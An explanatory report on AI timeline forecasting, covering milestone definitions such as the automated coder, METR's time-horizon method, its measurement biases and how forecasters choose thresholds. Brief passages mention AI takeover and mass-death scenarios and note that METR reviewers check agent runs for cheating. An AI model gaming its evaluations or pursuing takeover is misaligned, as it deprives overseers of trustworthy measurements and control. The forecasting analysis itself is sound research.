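# Placing AI Milestones on One Capability Scale: Time Horizons, Indices and Forecast Dates

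## Milestones as points on one scale

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the programming at an AI company or all the work that people now do at a computer. Academics, traders on prediction markets, staff of AI companies and a few small research groups publish such forecasts, with dates ranging from 2027 into the next century. Many of these forecasts use the same procedure. The forecaster picks a measurable quantity that rises as AI improves, decides what value each milestone requires, and extends the trend until it reaches that value.

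Forecast dates differ partly because forecasters are dating different events. In November 2026 METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, published a report on the pace of progress inside the AI company Anthropic, and a round of alarmed statements followed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported three of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected an "intelligence explosion" (AI improving AI at an accelerating rate) in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that some of the evidence, read naively, points to extreme superintelligence within a year. The three forecasts concern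 a rate of research, a catastrophe and a level of ability. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, published the same month, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) listed other events that people mean by a timeline, including the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover by AI, and the death of everyone.

Forecasters would still disagree even if they shared definitions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland used the same model and definition but put the same milestone at mid-2028 and mid-2030 respectively.

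### From coding to all cognitive work

The milestones with the most exact tests come from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its companion, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when the superhuman coder (SC) will arrive. An SC can do any coding task in AI research that an AI company's best engineer can do. With 5% of its computing budget, the company can run 30 SC agents for every research engineer it employs, and each agent works 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Together, the agents do the work of 900 top engineers for each research engineer on staff (own arithmetic). The definition does not include deciding which experiments to run.

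AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) switched to a weaker headline milestone, the automated coder (AC). In its thought experiment, a present-day company gives the system 5% of its compute and removes every human coder. The system is an AC if the work goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. Because the comparison is with coders who have no AI help, a company with an AC could still gain from keeping its engineers.

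A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) must also have what the group calls research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. It must qualify as an AC and, using a further 1% of the compute, match the taste of a staff in which every researcher is as good as the best one. The group's earlier definition also required a SAR to run 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies, so SAR forecasts from 2025 and late 2026 use different definitions.

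Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best people in almost every kind of cognitive work, including work outside an AI company. To qualify, a system must be able to fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, though it need not do them all at once. A system that fails at law, medicine or management could still qualify as an AC, but it would not be a TED-AI however well it codes.

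The time between the two milestones also has to be forecast. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 60% chance that fewer than three years would separate AC from artificial superintelligence, a milestone beyond TED-AI. By November 2026 the group expected the milestones to come much closer together. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought a SAR was likely in 2027 and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%, in both cases assuming that nobody deliberately slows development.

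Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed test. The AI Futures Project uses the term loosely for the whole set of milestones, and elsewhere as a synonym for TED-AI. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, compares the term to a fuzzy cloud that was useful from a distance but stopped being useful once AI systems were inside it. Because AI abilities are jagged, strong at some tasks and weak at others, she expects that systems may meet the rival definitions at widely separated dates. As evidence, she notes that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

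In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The 69-year gap is strange, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues take full automation to require economic deployment as well as ability, which would explain some of the gap if the respondents understood it that way. They also report that the framing of a question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, so some of the gap probably comes from the questionnaire.

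### Earlier common scales

Placing such milestones on one measurable scale shows their order and how far apart they are. The oldest candidate for that scale is computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the human brain in operations per second. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a brain. According to the AI Futures Project, she converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent amount of extra training compute, which gave her a single quantity, effective compute. Her median forecast was 2050 for an AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution.

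In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo proposes a scale based on human time. A system is a t-AGI if, across most kinds of cognitive work, it outperforms most experts who are given time t for each task. A one-second AGI answers trivia questions and recognises objects. A one-hour AGI sits exams, diagnoses patients and gives legal opinions. A one-day AGI develops new apps and reviews scientific papers, and a one-month AGI can found a startup and make scientific discoveries. Ngo stops at one year because he thinks a one-year AGI would beat humans at basically everything, since people can almost always split longer projects into parts that do not need a view of the whole.

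In 2023 Ngo thought existing systems were one-second AGIs and close to one-minute AGIs. Asked in the comments when AI would work coherently over several days, he guessed that t would rise tenfold every 18 months. Going from one second to a day of about 10,000 seconds takes four tenfold steps, so six years or a little more. A tenfold rise in 18 months is a doubling every 5.4 months (own arithmetic: 18 / log2(10)). In April 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months for METR's measure. The comparison is loose, because Ngo's t covers most cognitive tasks and METR's measure covers software work. Still, Ngo's guess, which he called haphazard, was a good one. Kokotajlo replied to Ngo at the time that growth would start slowly and then accelerate, because AI that is good at tasks of half an hour or so would generalise to longer ones and speed up AI research.

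### Scale, threshold and path

METR's time horizon gave the idea a measured series. The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which the system succeeds with a stated probability, 50% unless another figure stands beside it. Forecasts that use it have three parts:

- a scale, here the time horizon;
- a threshold for each milestone, the horizon at which the forecaster takes the milestone to be reached;
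- a path, the assumed growth of the horizon over calendar time.

The same parts can be used with any other quantity. The AI Futures Project also extrapolates revenue. The frontier AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year in late 2025, and if it grows 4.1-fold annually, it will reach $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, around the end of 2031. The scale and the path again come from data, but the threshold is a judgement, and the group concedes that nobody knows what revenue would count as AGI.

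The simplest path is a constant doubling time. After n doublings the horizon equals the current horizon times 2^n. Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for n gives the number of doublings still to come, and multiplying by the doubling time turns them into a date:

**date = start + doubling time × log2(threshold / current horizon)**

Lifland and Jurkovic published every input that the formula needs. As of March 2025 the best 80% horizon was 15 minutes, and their doubling time was 4.5 months. Jurkovic's median threshold for an SC was an 80% horizon of 1.5 work-months, about 250 hours. The calculation runs as follows (own arithmetic):

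- threshold / current horizon = 250 hours / 0.25 hours = 1,000
- log2(1,000) ≈ 10 doublings
- 10 × 4.5 months = 45 months, which leads from March 2025 to December 2028

Lifland's median threshold was ten work-years, or 20,000 hours. Reaching it takes 16.3 doublings, or 73 months, which puts the date at April 2031 (own arithmetic). The formula uses only the ratio of the threshold to the current horizon, so both must refer to the same success rate and the same kind of task. If the threshold is wrong by some factor, the date shifts in proportion to the logarithm of that factor. The current horizon is uncertain too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a range of 3.6 doublings (own arithmetic).

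Both forecasters' simulations gave medians of 2027, earlier than the bare formula, mostly because they allowed a substantial chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before and let AI speed up AI research along the way. A revision one month later moved Lifland's median to 2029. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a larger shift in the later AI Futures Model. Changing only the doubling difficulty growth factor, which sets how much harder or easier each successive doubling gets, could move the AC date from 2028 to 2049. The note's own milestone, 99% automation of AI research and development, also has to be placed on the scale.

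### What the formula assumes

The formula gives a date for any number that one puts into it. Whether the date means anything depends on four assumptions.

Putting milestones on one scale requires each to have a place on it, which is doubtful even for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say one of the method's "huge weaknesses" is that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. In the earlier discussion under Ngo's post, one commenter pointed out that summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing the design of a new kind of lidar are both one-month tasks, and expected AI to manage the summary soon but never the design without new algorithms. Ngo granted that AI would not master all one-month tasks at the same time, and claimed only that it would master them closer together than one would otherwise expect. A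 scale based on task length depends on that weaker claim. The placement of TED-AI is even less certain, since the AI Futures Project calls its own translation from research ability to general ability very rough.

Putting the milestones on one scale fixes their order, because a rising curve always reaches a higher threshold later. Part of that order is true by definition, since a SAR has to be an AC. The rest is an expectation about which skills come first. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from the summer of 2025 with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. Of the 25, 17 described a progression in which AI masters coding and then grows into AI research, but this is opinion. Evidence from August 2026 points the other way. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests research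 taste, that put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on its verifiable tasks, while the AI Futures forecasters still placed AC in the future. If taste can arrive before full coding ability, the gap between AC and SAR could shrink to almost nothing, and two separate thresholds would overstate it.

A milestone can be placed on a capability scale only if progress on the scale brings progress on what the milestone requires. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that this link is weak. He finds that the length of real research task that AI could handle at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR's November report seems to conflict with this, since it describes progress at Anthropic as very roughly twice as fast as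 in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. But Mother Jones notes that this pace refers to scores on well-specified tests, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Settling the matter would take test scores and records of real work from the same company over the same months.

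Finally, the threshold must not depend on how AI climbed the scale. Kokotajlo ran into this problem in December 2025. The horizon had been growing faster since 2024, and he thought the most likely reason was that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. He could put the faster doubling time into his model, but he doubted that he should then keep the same AC threshold, because a different slope changed how he interpreted horizon lengths in general. A model that reaches a one-month horizon through heavy practice on tasks with clear scoring may lack skills that a model with slower, broader training would have had at the same horizon. If so, the AC threshold should rise as growth speeds up, and AC would arrive later than the faster doubling time alone implies. In April 2026 Kokotajlo instead lowered the threshold from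 an 80% horizon of three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

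## How a time horizon is measured

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR measures a time horizon. METR collects tasks of many lengths, times skilled people on them, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates each agent's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80%. An 80% horizon of one work-year therefore means a predicted 80% success rate on tasks that take skilled people one work-year.

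### From tasks to a curve

The original suite had 170 tasks. HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems, supplied 97 that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning engineering problems, which METR counts as eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, single steps of software work lasting one to 30 seconds, so that it could also measure models as weak as GPT-2. In one of the shortest tasks, a model has to identify which of four files is a shell script (three seconds). In a task near the middle, it has to convert data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples (56 minutes). In one of the longest, it has to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 (eight hours). A program scores every answer.

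METR pays contractors, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt the tasks under timed conditions. These professionals have about five years of experience in the relevant fields on average, and they earn bonuses for success and speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If METR has no successful time, a researcher estimates the length. On RE-Bench, everyone instead gets eight hours, and the pass mark is the average score that people reached in about that time.

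An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software through which it runs commands and edits files. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task and recorded a pass or a fail. METR now makes six runs, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts its current estimates, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The fitted curve has the form

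**success rate = σ(β × (log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)**

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 0.5. For each agent, METR finds the h and β that make its observed passes and fails most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes.

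Suppose an agent passes 50% of four-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks. The numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural ones (own arithmetic):

- The success rate is 50% at four hours, so h = 4 hours.
- A success rate of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and log 4 ≈ 1.386.
- At one hour, β × (log 4 − log 1) must equal 1.386, so β = 1.
- At 16 hours the curve gives σ(log 4 − log 16) = σ(−1.386), or 20%.

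Real results never lie exactly on such a curve, and METR has to settle for the best fit.

### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

Solving the same equation for a success rate of 80% gives

**80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)**

With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, or one hour in the example. With β = 0.6, the curve is flatter, and an agent with the same four-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 24 minutes (own arithmetic). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to β between about 0.8 and 1 (own arithmetic). Success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so an agent that completes some long tasks still fails a fair number of much shorter ones.

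METR reads the 80% horizon off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. The curve cannot bend separately at the top and bottom, so results on long tasks affect the 80% figure. One of the paper's lead authors, writing for METR nine months later, noted that an agent's 80% horizon can drop because the agent got better at very hard tasks. Results on short tasks also affect the 50% horizon. In a March analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) changed Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The fit could be much steeper without the odd failures on easy tasks.

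The same analysis tested a version in which all models share one slope, and that version predicted results on unseen task families better than any alternative. If it is right, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every model, and the measured differences in that ratio are mostly noise. Using the 80% horizon then gives a forecaster no information about reliability beyond the 50% horizon.

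### The measured series

In January, METR (2026) replaced the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the suite to 228 tasks, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In March it corrected a mistake in the fitting, a penalty on steep slopes that had made the curves slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

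The table gives 95% intervals in brackets. The uncorrected figures come from METR's January comparison. The corrected figures, shown for the newest models, come from METR's data file as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduced it in October 2026.

| Model and release | 50%, original suite | 50%, Time Horizon 1.1, uncorrected | 50%, Time Horizon 1.1, corrected | 80%, Time Horizon 1.1, corrected |
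|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | | |
| GPT-4 1106 (November 2023) | 8.5 min (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) | | |
| o3 (April 2025) | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) | | |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 86 min (44–144) | 101 min (58–170) | | |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) | | |
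| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | | | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | | | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (added May 2026) | | | at least 16 h | |

The new suite lowered GPT-4's time horizon and raised GPT-5's, which steepened the trend since 2023. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulties, so the two suites measure slightly different things. The software that runs the tests also changed, with smaller effects. On the old tasks, this change alone lowered o3's time horizon from 94 minutes to 78.

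The 50% horizon roughly doubled between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon rose by 6%. At a doubling time of 4.5 months, the first change equals 4.6 months of progress and the second less than two weeks (own arithmetic). Both models' intervals are so wide that neither progress estimate is very reliable.

METR computes the intervals with a bootstrap. It randomly resamples task families, tasks and runs from its own data, refits the curve, and repeats this many times. The interval therefore mainly reflects which tasks happen to be in the suite. For Opus 4.6, the upper end lies far beyond the longest task, which is under 30 hours. The model solved some of the hardest problems, so METR had too few failures to limit the estimate from above (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Individual tasks also strongly affect the estimate at this level. When METR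 left out the tasks whose text is public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because of its high scores on the five remaining RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon, so comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than any single horizon.

METR later used tasks from outside this suite. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results on public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the updated plot includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. As tasks get longer, a horizon depends more on how METR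 arrives at the human times.

### Whose hours, and how METR counts them

In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a co-author of the original paper, says METR wants to time people who would plausibly do such tasks in real life, since timing a random passer-by would reveal little. That still leaves a wide choice of people. Top engineers at AI companies would be faster than the contractors, so timing them instead would shorten every horizon. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the baseliners are a very small and biased sample of the authors' peers. This objection is stronger for the length of a particular task, where METR often has only one or two successful attempts, than for the trend, because a bias that stretched all task lengths by the same factor would not change the doubling time.

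Familiarity with the work affects completion time even more than skill does. Kwa and colleagues timed maintainers and outside contractors on a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue, adding simple comments across ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, and the AI agents failed it in every run. Across these issues, the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times but not the maintainers'. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. Dividing a 12-hour horizon by 5 to 18 gives 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of a maintainer's time (own arithmetic). The correction for METR's suite is probably smaller, because METR designed those tasks to need little background. Still, a forecaster who sets a threshold in experienced staff's hours and compares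 it with horizons in contractors' hours will get a date that is too early.

METR leaves out failed attempts when it measures how long tasks take people. If one person solves a task in two hours and two others give up after five, METR records two hours. Kwa and colleagues excluded failures because many seemed to have little to do with difficulty, but they concede that this biases task lengths downwards, most of all for long tasks. An alternative is survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a study early. It would treat the two failures as evidence that those people needed more than five hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), estimates that counting failures would raise horizons by 28 to 47%.

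Using the geometric mean also shortens the estimated task lengths. For successful times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the arithmetic mean 2.5 (own arithmetic). METR prefers the geometric mean because a few very slow people would dominate the arithmetic mean, and because it predicts the success of AI models better. Across the suite, the arithmetic mean would make the estimated task lengths about 25% longer.

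METR probably overestimates the length of its longest tasks, because most of those lengths are noisy estimates, and the largest of a set of noisy estimates tend to be too large. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1 have measured human times. Where METR had both an estimate and successful attempts, 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length, as far as the attempts could establish it. METR tried to gauge the effect on the horizon by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how much the horizon rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7.6. The correction is very uncertain, because the same amount of added noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

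Estimates of how long tasks take people can distort the growth of time horizons, as well as their level, if the errors are larger for short tasks than for long ones. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, includes annotators' guesses of how long an engineer who already knows the code would need to fix each one. Four bugs labelled as under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while the longer ones that METR checked took about as long as predicted. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, using the annotators' times, and 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks. The stronger o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes, so growth between the two models looks much faster on SWE-bench Verified.

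The biases from omitted failures and from noisy estimates shift horizons in opposite directions, and nobody has settled which is larger. ErnestScribbler found that if human times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ from one another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 either way. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at a doubling time of 4.5 months (own arithmetic). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The data did not allow a test of whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which could change the doubling time.

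The curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed most of that flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024, so some of the doublings in those years may have been easier to achieve than others.

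### The baseliners' own horizon

Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to the baseliners and got a horizon of about 90 minutes. One would expect around eight hours, since METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. On many of the longer tasks, fewer than half of their attempts succeeded.

Kwa and colleagues think the 90-minute figure is artificially low. The pay scheme gave contractors who were stuck a reason to guess, or to give up and move on to a task they were more likely to complete. Others lacked the expertise a task needed, or stopped for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. If the figure were accurate, o3, which has a 110-minute horizon in the same paper, would already have been outperforming professional engineers in the spring of 2025.

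A task's length is calculated only from the times of the baseliners who finished it, even if most did not. An agent with an eight-hour horizon passes about half of the tasks that took successful baseliners eight hours, which may well be a higher success rate than the baseliners had as a group. Matching a person who has eight hours to spend is therefore a different and possibly easier test than reaching an eight-hour horizon.

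### What a horizon does not tell a user

A 12-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, measured by how long it would take a person, not how long the AI works alone. Agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, however long the agent ran, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its long tasks are hard to divide this way, such as debugging a complex system where each repair uncovers the next fault.

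A user also cannot hand over every task shorter than 12 hours, because the model fails half of the tasks at its horizon and some well below it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon on the original suite, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone delegating a new task does not know which group it belongs to, so a person still has to check the work. Some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, but METR cannot measure horizons at such rates. For 99% it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty.

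The suite also leaves out most work that a program cannot score. METR has found that models succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole result instead. In the November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

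## Choosing the time horizon that counts as a milestone

Forecasters can take the current horizon from METR's tests, but they have to estimate the threshold themselves. No SC or AC existed when they wrote, so they judged what horizon such a system would need from what they knew of the work. Their estimates range from about a month of work to more than a century. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland calls the choice of threshold one of the two biggest limitations of forecasting with time horizons, because people "disagree wildly" about the level of ability that full coding automation requires.

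| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Threshold | Success rate | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | none, a marker on the trend | 1 work-month (167 hours) | 50% | |
| Jurkovic, April 2025 | SC | 1.5 work-months (250 hours) | 80% | 16 hours to 2 work-years |
| Lifland, April 2025, real work | SC | 6 work-months (1,000 hours) | 80% | 1 week to 12 years |
| Lifland, April 2025, extended METR suite | SC | 10 work-years (20,000 hours) | 80% | 1 month to 1,200 years |
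| Kokotajlo, before April 2026 | AC | 3 work-years (6,000 hours) | 80% | |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AC | 1 work-year (2,000 hours) | 80% | |
| Lifland, April 2026 | AC | 125 work-years (250,000 hours) | 80% | |

METR uses one work-month only as a reference point. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) lists the doubling time and the date when the trend reaches one work-month, 2030, as the numbers that mattered most. It also calls it "fraught" to speculate about what an AI with a horizon of months or years could do. One work-month is the lowest figure, but it is still far beyond the data, since METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current suite.

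### From six work-months to ten work-years

Lifland and Jurkovic explain in an appendix how Lifland reached his SC threshold. He first estimated the time horizon needed on the real coding work of an AI company, assuming the human times came from the best engineers working under strong incentives. His median was six work-months. He thought an AI that could fairly consistently finish six-month tasks should be able to automate large coding projects, and a horizon under a week seemed highly unlikely to be enough. He then converted the estimate into the units of METR's suite, assuming that METR extended the suite to much longer tasks and kept timing people as it does now. This raised his median twentyfold, to ten work-years.

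Part of the increase comes from using the times of METR's contractors, who are slower than the engineers Lifland had in mind. If a company's best engineer needs six months for a job and METR's contractors would need three years, the job is a three-year task on METR's scale, and an AI needs a three-year horizon to cover it. On METR's own code, contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Applying that ratio in full to six work-months gives 2.5 to 9 work-years (own arithmetic). Lifland did not apply it in full, because a newcomer has time to learn the code on a long task.

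He also thought that a longer METR suite would still leave out some of what makes real work hard, and guessed that the most important omission was weak feedback. A program scores every METR task, but an engineer at an AI company may not learn for weeks whether a design was a mistake. An AI could therefore do well on METR's tasks and still fail at company jobs of the same length, which is a reason to require a longer horizon. But some of METR's scoring is unrealistically strict. When the program rejects an answer that a colleague would accept after a small fix, the suite is harder than the job, and a shorter horizon would be enough.

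Lifland put no number on any of these adjustments. The factor of 20 is his overall judgement, and he is very uncertain about it. His interval runs from one month to 1,200 years, which is almost 14 doublings, whereas METR measured about eight between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (own arithmetic). He defended the upper end by saying that the gap between METR's suite and real work, or between METR's contractors and an AI company's best engineers, might be huge.

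Jurkovic applied no such conversion. The baseliners' own horizon was about 90 minutes, so he inferred that an AI with that horizon might already outperform people at many coding tasks. He considered ten years a sensible upper bound on the task length an AI would need to handle. He expected that even an AI with a horizon of one work-month on METR's scale would automate large parts of AI research with a little input from colleagues.

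His argument has two weak points. The baseliners' 90-minute horizon probably understates what skilled people can do. An SC must also do more than automate large parts of AI research, since by definition it handles every coding task that the best engineer can. GPT-5 had a horizon of more than three hours in August 2025, yet in April 2026 the AI Futures forecasters still placed even the weaker AC at least two years away. Passing the baseliners' horizon did not bring full automation, although Jurkovic's threshold of 250 hours at 80% success remains untested.

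Neither threshold includes the SC's thirtyfold speed. Lifland and Jurkovic required the AI to finish each task at least as quickly and cheaply as a person. They added a separate delay, with a median of four calendar months, for becoming 30 times faster and cheaper. They estimated that this step would take 6.9 months from human speed and cost, but shortened it because AI systems were already faster and cheaper than people on METR's tasks.

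Their second forecasting method first estimated when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench's eight-hour problems. The next milestone, which used a lower threshold, was an AI that could complete projects of about one work-month with 80% success, changing up to 10,000 lines of code, given clear instructions and automatic tests. The method then added time for each feature of real work that such projects lack. The two forecasters guessed that AI would have a horizon of about six months once it had mastered all of these features. Lifland trusted this method more because it represents the gaps between tests and real work explicitly instead of including them in one very large horizon. When he revised both models in May 2025, he changed how they treated research progress and growth but kept the same thresholds.

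### Why 80% success

Lifland and Jurkovic calculate that an AI as good as the baseliners would match METR's stated human time somewhat less than half the time, so requiring a 50% success rate of an SC is stricter than requiring parity with the baseliners. Suppose five engineers try a task. Three finish, in two, four and eight hours, and two give up. METR drops the failures and takes the geometric mean of the rest, which is four hours. Only two of the five finished within four hours, so an exact AI copy of this group that had to be at least as fast as the stated human time would succeed 40% of the time (own arithmetic).

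Current AI systems have much more uneven skills than copies of the group would. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that a system with a 40% success rate at human cost and speed would reach only 45 to 50% if it had ten times as long. A person who runs out of time usually gains more from extra hours. This suggests that the AI fails mainly because it lacks some skill the task needs, and that a company handing all its coding to such a system would find some jobs it could never finish. Lifland and Jurkovic thought that current AI might need a success rate of 90% or more. They settled on 80% for an SC because they expected it to be much more rounded, and good at planning and at correcting its own mistakes. The choice was also convenient because METR already published 80% horizons.

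They left uncertainty about the success rate out of their simulation, reasoning that a stricter rate has the same effect as a longer horizon. On METR's fitted curve this is correct, so thresholds that use different rates can be compared. Because 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, METR's marker of one work-month at 50% equals 28 to 42 hours at 80% (own arithmetic). Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 work-months at 80% is therefore six to nine times as high as METR's, rather than 1.5 times.

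The conversion is less dependable at very high success rates. If an AC had to complete one-month tasks 98% of the time, it would need an 80% horizon of 12 to 23 work-months, given the slopes that Kwa and colleagues found (own arithmetic: (49/4)^(1/β), with β between 0.8 and 1). Forecasters who disagree only about the required reliability could therefore ask for horizons as far apart as one month and a year or two. No measurement can settle the conversion, because METR's suite is too small to show how often models fail on tasks they should find easy.

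### One work-year or 125 for the automated coder

Lifland set his median for the 80% horizon that an AC needs at 125 work-years. The AI Futures Model's website displays this requirement as 130 years. The AI Futures Project told a reader who noticed the mismatch that the page rounds the number.

Lifland's AC threshold of 125 work-years is 12.5 times the ten work-years he required for an SC less than a year earlier (own arithmetic), which is strange because AC is the weaker milestone. The definitions don't explain the increase, because the SC horizon threshold never included an SC's extra speed, and both systems have to do the work of a company's whole coding staff. Lifland's view of what that work demands must have changed, though 125 work-years is still well inside the interval he gave in 2025.

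Lifland explained his differences with Kokotajlo in a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog. He thought that Kokotajlo would accept a lower success rate from an AC, and that Kokotajlo expected the tasks it must automate to take less time. The second difference arises partly from how each of them counts work that many people do in parallel. If 25 engineers spend five years on a training system, the project contains 125 work-years of labour, but its longest chain of sequential steps takes at most five years (own arithmetic). METR describes a horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace, which favours the five-year figure. But someone has to divide the project, keep 25 people's code compatible and repair the design when the parts do not fit. An AC must do this too, so the serial count probably understates the difficulty. Counting every hour, however, treats 25 separate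 repairs as one enormous task.

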